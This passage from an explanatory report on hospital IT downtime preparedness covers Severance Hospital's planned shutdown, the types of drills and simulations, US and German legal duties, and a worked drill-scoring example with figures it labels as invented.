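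A test should include logging in, because a backup that needs the same login service as the main system may fail with it. Staff from each profession should also check that they can see the information they need. A pharmacist quoted by AMC PSO logged on to the pharmacy's backup computer and found that nobody had given the pharmacy access to laboratory results. Without those results, pharmacists could not adjust doses for patients with poor kidney function.

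A hospital that relies only on electronic backups has no defence against a cyberattack that disables those too. Elkind and colleagues describe a psychiatric hospital that lost its electronic record for 32 days in the attack on Universal Health Services. Its downtime computers were also unusable, so staff had to find paper forms to use instead.

### The planned shutdown in Seoul

*Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes how Severance Hospital in Seoul switched off its main system for about 90 minutes to replace old servers. The hospital chose 2 a.m. on Sunday 13 August 2023, when it had 1,936 inpatients, 32 emergency patients and four emergency operations under way. Staff looked up existing records in a read-only copy and entered new orders in a program that the hospital had built inside Microsoft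 Teams, its messaging system.

Doctors issued 22 prescriptions: ten for medicines, nine for laboratory tests and three for other examinations. On average, a prescription took 18 minutes 40 seconds from issue to completion, including 8 minutes 3 seconds before a nurse confirmed it. A doctor using such a program should therefore also phone the nurse about an urgent order.

Jo and colleagues concluded that the delay posed no significant obstacle to care. This is plausible for routine orders, but they did not report urgent orders separately or give the longest wait. They also did not compare the times with those on a normal night or with paper, so the test cannot show that the program was faster than either.

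In a survey afterwards, 83 of 93 respondents found the ordering program helpful. Only 11 said they could always write or carry out a paper prescription, while 74 would need instructions and eight could not do it at all. About a third of the program's 282 users responded, and those who liked it may have been more willing to reply. Even so, the answers suggest that the hospital needs printed instructions beside its paper forms.

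The test leaves several things unproved:

- **Daytime workload.** The hospital handled about 15 prescriptions an hour. If each of its 1,936 inpatients needed just two new orders between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., it would have to handle about 387 an hour.
- **An unannounced failure.** Staff had attended training and mock drills, and the IT team copied the latest patient list into the program just before the shutdown. In a sudden failure, the list could be missing the newest patients, who often need the most orders.
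- **A network failure.** Both backups need the network, as Jo and colleagues acknowledge.
- **A long outage.** Doctors received their orders by email afterwards and had to re-enter them in the main system. That is manageable for 22 orders but not for thousands.

### Choosing an exercise

Hospitals can test a plan by discussing it, simulating a failure, surprising staff with a drill or turning a system off.

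| Exercise | What it reveals | Main risk | Measured effect on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop discussion | Missing decisions, roles and contacts | False confidence | Reported gains in confidence, without figures |
| Simulation of a unit | Whether staff notice the fault and can still treat patients | Staff are away from their patients | In one study, about 60% of nurses noticed a fault |
| Unannounced drill | Whether the people on duty can find and use the plan | Distraction from real patients | Indirect evidence, from infection drills |
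| Deliberate shutdown | Hidden dependencies and the real workload | The system may not return on time | Prescription times in Seoul, with no comparison |

None of these studies shows that staff who took part in an exercise did better in a later outage than staff who did not.

In a tabletop exercise, people sit together and talk through an imagined failure. *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity* describes clinicians doing this for failures of patient records, laboratory equipment and treatment systems. They recalled a lack of leadership and clear protocols during earlier night-time outages, and senior staff suggested using the action cards that hospitals have for other major incidents. Citing research by Roush's team, Elkind and colleagues say that tabletop exercises can improve nurses' confidence and performance, but they give no figures. Discussion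 alone cannot show whether the phone number on an action card works.

A simulation requires people to act. In *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, nurses each worked a simulated night shift caring for three patients played by actors. In the scenario, attackers had tampered with the monitors, and only about 60% of the 20 nurses recognized that something was wrong with the equipment, according to Bae and colleagues. A tabletop exercise would not have revealed this, because the facilitator normally begins by telling everyone what has failed. *Design and Pilot Study of a High-Fidelity Medical Simulation* (Marsh-Armstrong, Pacheco and colleagues, 2024) linked four intensive care patients in one cyberattack scenario, which is useful because a real outage affects all of them at once.

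Simulating a whole hospital takes more people. Ulm's exercise in May 2022 compressed a 72-hour outage into three hours. The pharmacy, laboratory, radiology department and data centre practised their own work while the hospital's leaders handled a series of invented problems. Afterwards, participants' ratings came to 85 out of 100 for the value of the exercise but only 34 for how well prepared they and the hospital were. Pfenninger and colleagues thought the eight months of preparation had done more good than the exercise itself.

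Bae and colleagues ran the exercise on computers. At Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea, 60 staff guided seven simulated outpatients through a virtual copy of the building, and all seven completed their visits. By the paper's figures, the session took about 79 staff-hours, compared with about 150 for the previous year's conventional training. The 79 hours exclude the work of building the virtual hospital. The session's 80% "readiness" score measured the software rather than the staff, and the scenario assumed a working network.

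An unannounced drill tests whoever is on duty. Most of the evidence on these drills comes from emergencies other than downtime. In *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases*, people posing as infectious patients visited New York health centres. About 95% of the participants who gave feedback found the drills plausible, and the drills exposed problems such as delays at registration. For downtime, an assessor can give a nurse a fictional patient's details and ask for a paper medication order. Every form should carry the word "drill" so that nobody treats a real patient from it, and the nurse in charge should be able to cancel the drill if the unit is too busy.

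ONC advises at least one unannounced drill a year. Elkind and colleagues suggest monthly drills across all shifts until staff are comfortable, then quarterly drills. These intervals are expert advice, but monthly drills would reach more people, since one drill a year would miss most night and weekend staff.

Scantlebury and colleagues recommend that hospitals deliberately take services down to test their backups and crisis plans. They interviewed 16 staff at a hospital that had no agreed hospital-wide crisis plan when its laboratory results disappeared. Surgeons, who soon had a flow chart showing which operations could go ahead, saw little risk to patients. Junior doctors on the wards struggled more without blood results. These accounts are a good reason to test plans in advance, but the study did not test a deliberate shutdown, so it cannot show that the benefits outweigh the risk.

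The main risk is that the system does not return on time. *Operational disruption in healthcare associated with software functionality issue* (Jabin, 2024) describes a planned update to patient monitors in Sweden. The software showed a green light, so technicians thought they had finished. The next morning, about half of the updated monitoring stations needed another restart, and the wards had arranged no extra staff to watch patients while the screens were off.

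Hospitals can get much of the benefit of a deliberate shutdown from the planned downtime they already need for maintenance. During it, they can send observers to the wards to time a few fictional orders and see who finds the forms. A deliberate daytime shutdown makes sense only after the plan has worked in drills and at night. It should begin with one function on one ward, with extra staff present and someone ready to end the test.

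### Legal duties and advice

In the US, the main legal duty on data comes from the security rule of HIPAA, the health information law. It requires hospitals to have a contingency plan that includes data backups, a way to restore lost data, and procedures for protecting electronic health information while operating in emergency mode. Testing the plan and ranking systems by importance are "addressable", meaning a hospital must do them if they are reasonable and appropriate. If they are not, it must document why and adopt an equivalent measure where reasonable.

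In January 2025, the US health department proposed a stricter rule that would remove most of the distinction between required and addressable measures and require written procedures for restoring critical systems within 72 hours. A proposal is not binding until the department issues a final rule, so hospitals should check its current status before relying on either version. Restoring systems within 72 hours could still be too late to save a patient whose infusion runs out in the first hour.

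Medicare also requires hospitals that treat its patients to have an emergency plan based on their own assessment of risks, train their staff and run two exercises a year. The exercises do not have to involve a computer failure, so a hospital could comply by rehearsing for a flood and a bus crash, for example. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, has its own emergency standards and, according to Elkind and colleagues, counts IT failures and cyberattacks among the hazards hospitals should consider. Accreditation is voluntary, but many hospitals use it to show that they meet Medicare's conditions.

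The SAFER Guides are advice, although ONC marks 10 of the 13 contingency practices as "Required", meaning that a federal rule or Medicare condition calls for them. ONC rates the evidence as "Medium" for the other three, which cover restarting data links, dealing with slow systems and reviewing outages longer than 24 hours. The specific figures, such as eight hours of forms or hourly updates, are examples of how to carry out a practice. ONC states that following the guides does not guarantee compliance with HIPAA or Medicare's conditions.

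Medicare also has a reporting measure based on the SAFER Guides. ONC's *SAFER Guides* (2025), the web page for the series, lists the 2016 editions for this measure. Medicare revises its reporting rules regularly, so a hospital should confirm which edition it needs before completing the assessment.

According to Pfenninger and colleagues, German law in 2023 treated hospitals with more than 30,000 inpatient cases a year as critical infrastructure. These hospitals had to take appropriate precautions against IT disruption and, from May 2023, use systems that detect attacks. Smaller hospitals had been required to secure their IT since the start of 2022. These duties mainly concern protecting computers, and a hospital can protect its computers well without having told its nurses what to do if that protection fails.

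### A good plan that staff could not use

Elkind and colleagues describe a large teaching hospital in central California that had most of what these guides recommend. Each unit had a downtime computer with a red and white keyboard, a well-organized green binder of instructions, and a red phone that did not use the computer network. The network then failed for eight hours during a weekend day shift, and the desk and wireless phones stopped working too.

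The staff on duty did not remember the red phones existed. Nobody had used the phones since they were installed, and they were unlabeled and hard to see. Planned downtime always took place at night, so day staff had little practice, and weekend shifts often had newer or relief nurses in charge. Two days later, an audit found that several units had not entered their paper records as the binder instructed.

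The hospital had nearly finished designing a downtime drill when the network failed, and it began using the drill two weeks later. Assessors ask a nurse to do tasks such as finding the binder, printing a medication record from the downtime computer and calling for help on the red phone. They record whether the nurse managed each task independently, with coaching or only with complete assistance. These ratings are more useful than a pass or fail because someone who needs a hint needs less training than someone who cannot start.

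### Scoring a drill

The English hospital that lost its laboratory results reviewed its incident reports and found that the outage had harmed nobody. But a consultant told Scantlebury and colleagues that one patient, though not harmed, had been treated unnecessarily because the usual checks on samples were missing. A drill gives clearer results than incident reports because the assessors know the right answers in advance.

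Suppose a hospital's records show that it has carried out all 13 of ONC's contingency practices. On a Saturday evening, it runs an unannounced drill with 20 staff in four teams. Each team must get lorazepam for a fictional patient having a seizure. Assessors time each team from when the doctor asks for the drug until the correct dose is at the bedside. They also check how staff identify patients, plant ten calculation errors in paper orders, and ask everyone to find the downtime forms within three minutes.

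Six weeks later, the hospital repeats the drill with different staff and new errors. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Target | First drill | Second drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first urgent dose, by team | 5 minutes or less | 3, 4, 4 and 19 minutes | 3, 3, 4 and 5 minutes |
| Patients correctly identified | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Planted calculation errors caught | 10 of 10, and every tenfold error | 7 of 10, with one tenfold insulin error missed | 8 of 10, with no tenfold error missed |
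| Staff who found the forms without help | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

A dangerous failure should fail the whole drill, however good the average is. In the first drill, three of four teams (75%) met the time target, and the other results were 95%, 70% and 60%. The average is 75%, which would pass if the hospital had set the pass mark at 70%. But one patient would have gone 19 minutes without seizure treatment, and another would have received ten times the intended dose of insulin.

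The reasons behind the scores are more useful than the scores. The slow team looked for the emergency kit in the place listed in the binder, but someone had moved it during building work. When they tried to call the pharmacy, the number on the contact list worked only over the network. Nine of the 11 permanent staff found the forms, compared with three of the nine temporary staff. The hospital therefore corrects the binder and the phone list, and shows temporary staff the forms at the start of each shift. The missed insulin error is the only problem that calls for calculation practice.

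Staff did better in the second drill, but some of the improvement could be luck. Catching eight of ten errors instead of seven is weak evidence of improvement, and the new errors may have been easier to spot. Staff who misidentify one patient in 50 would still get 40 in a row right about 45% of the time. The assessors should keep adding results from later drills, including some at 3 a.m. They should also count how often staff wrongly challenge a correct order, because people who know they are being tested may question everything, which would slow treatment in a real outage.
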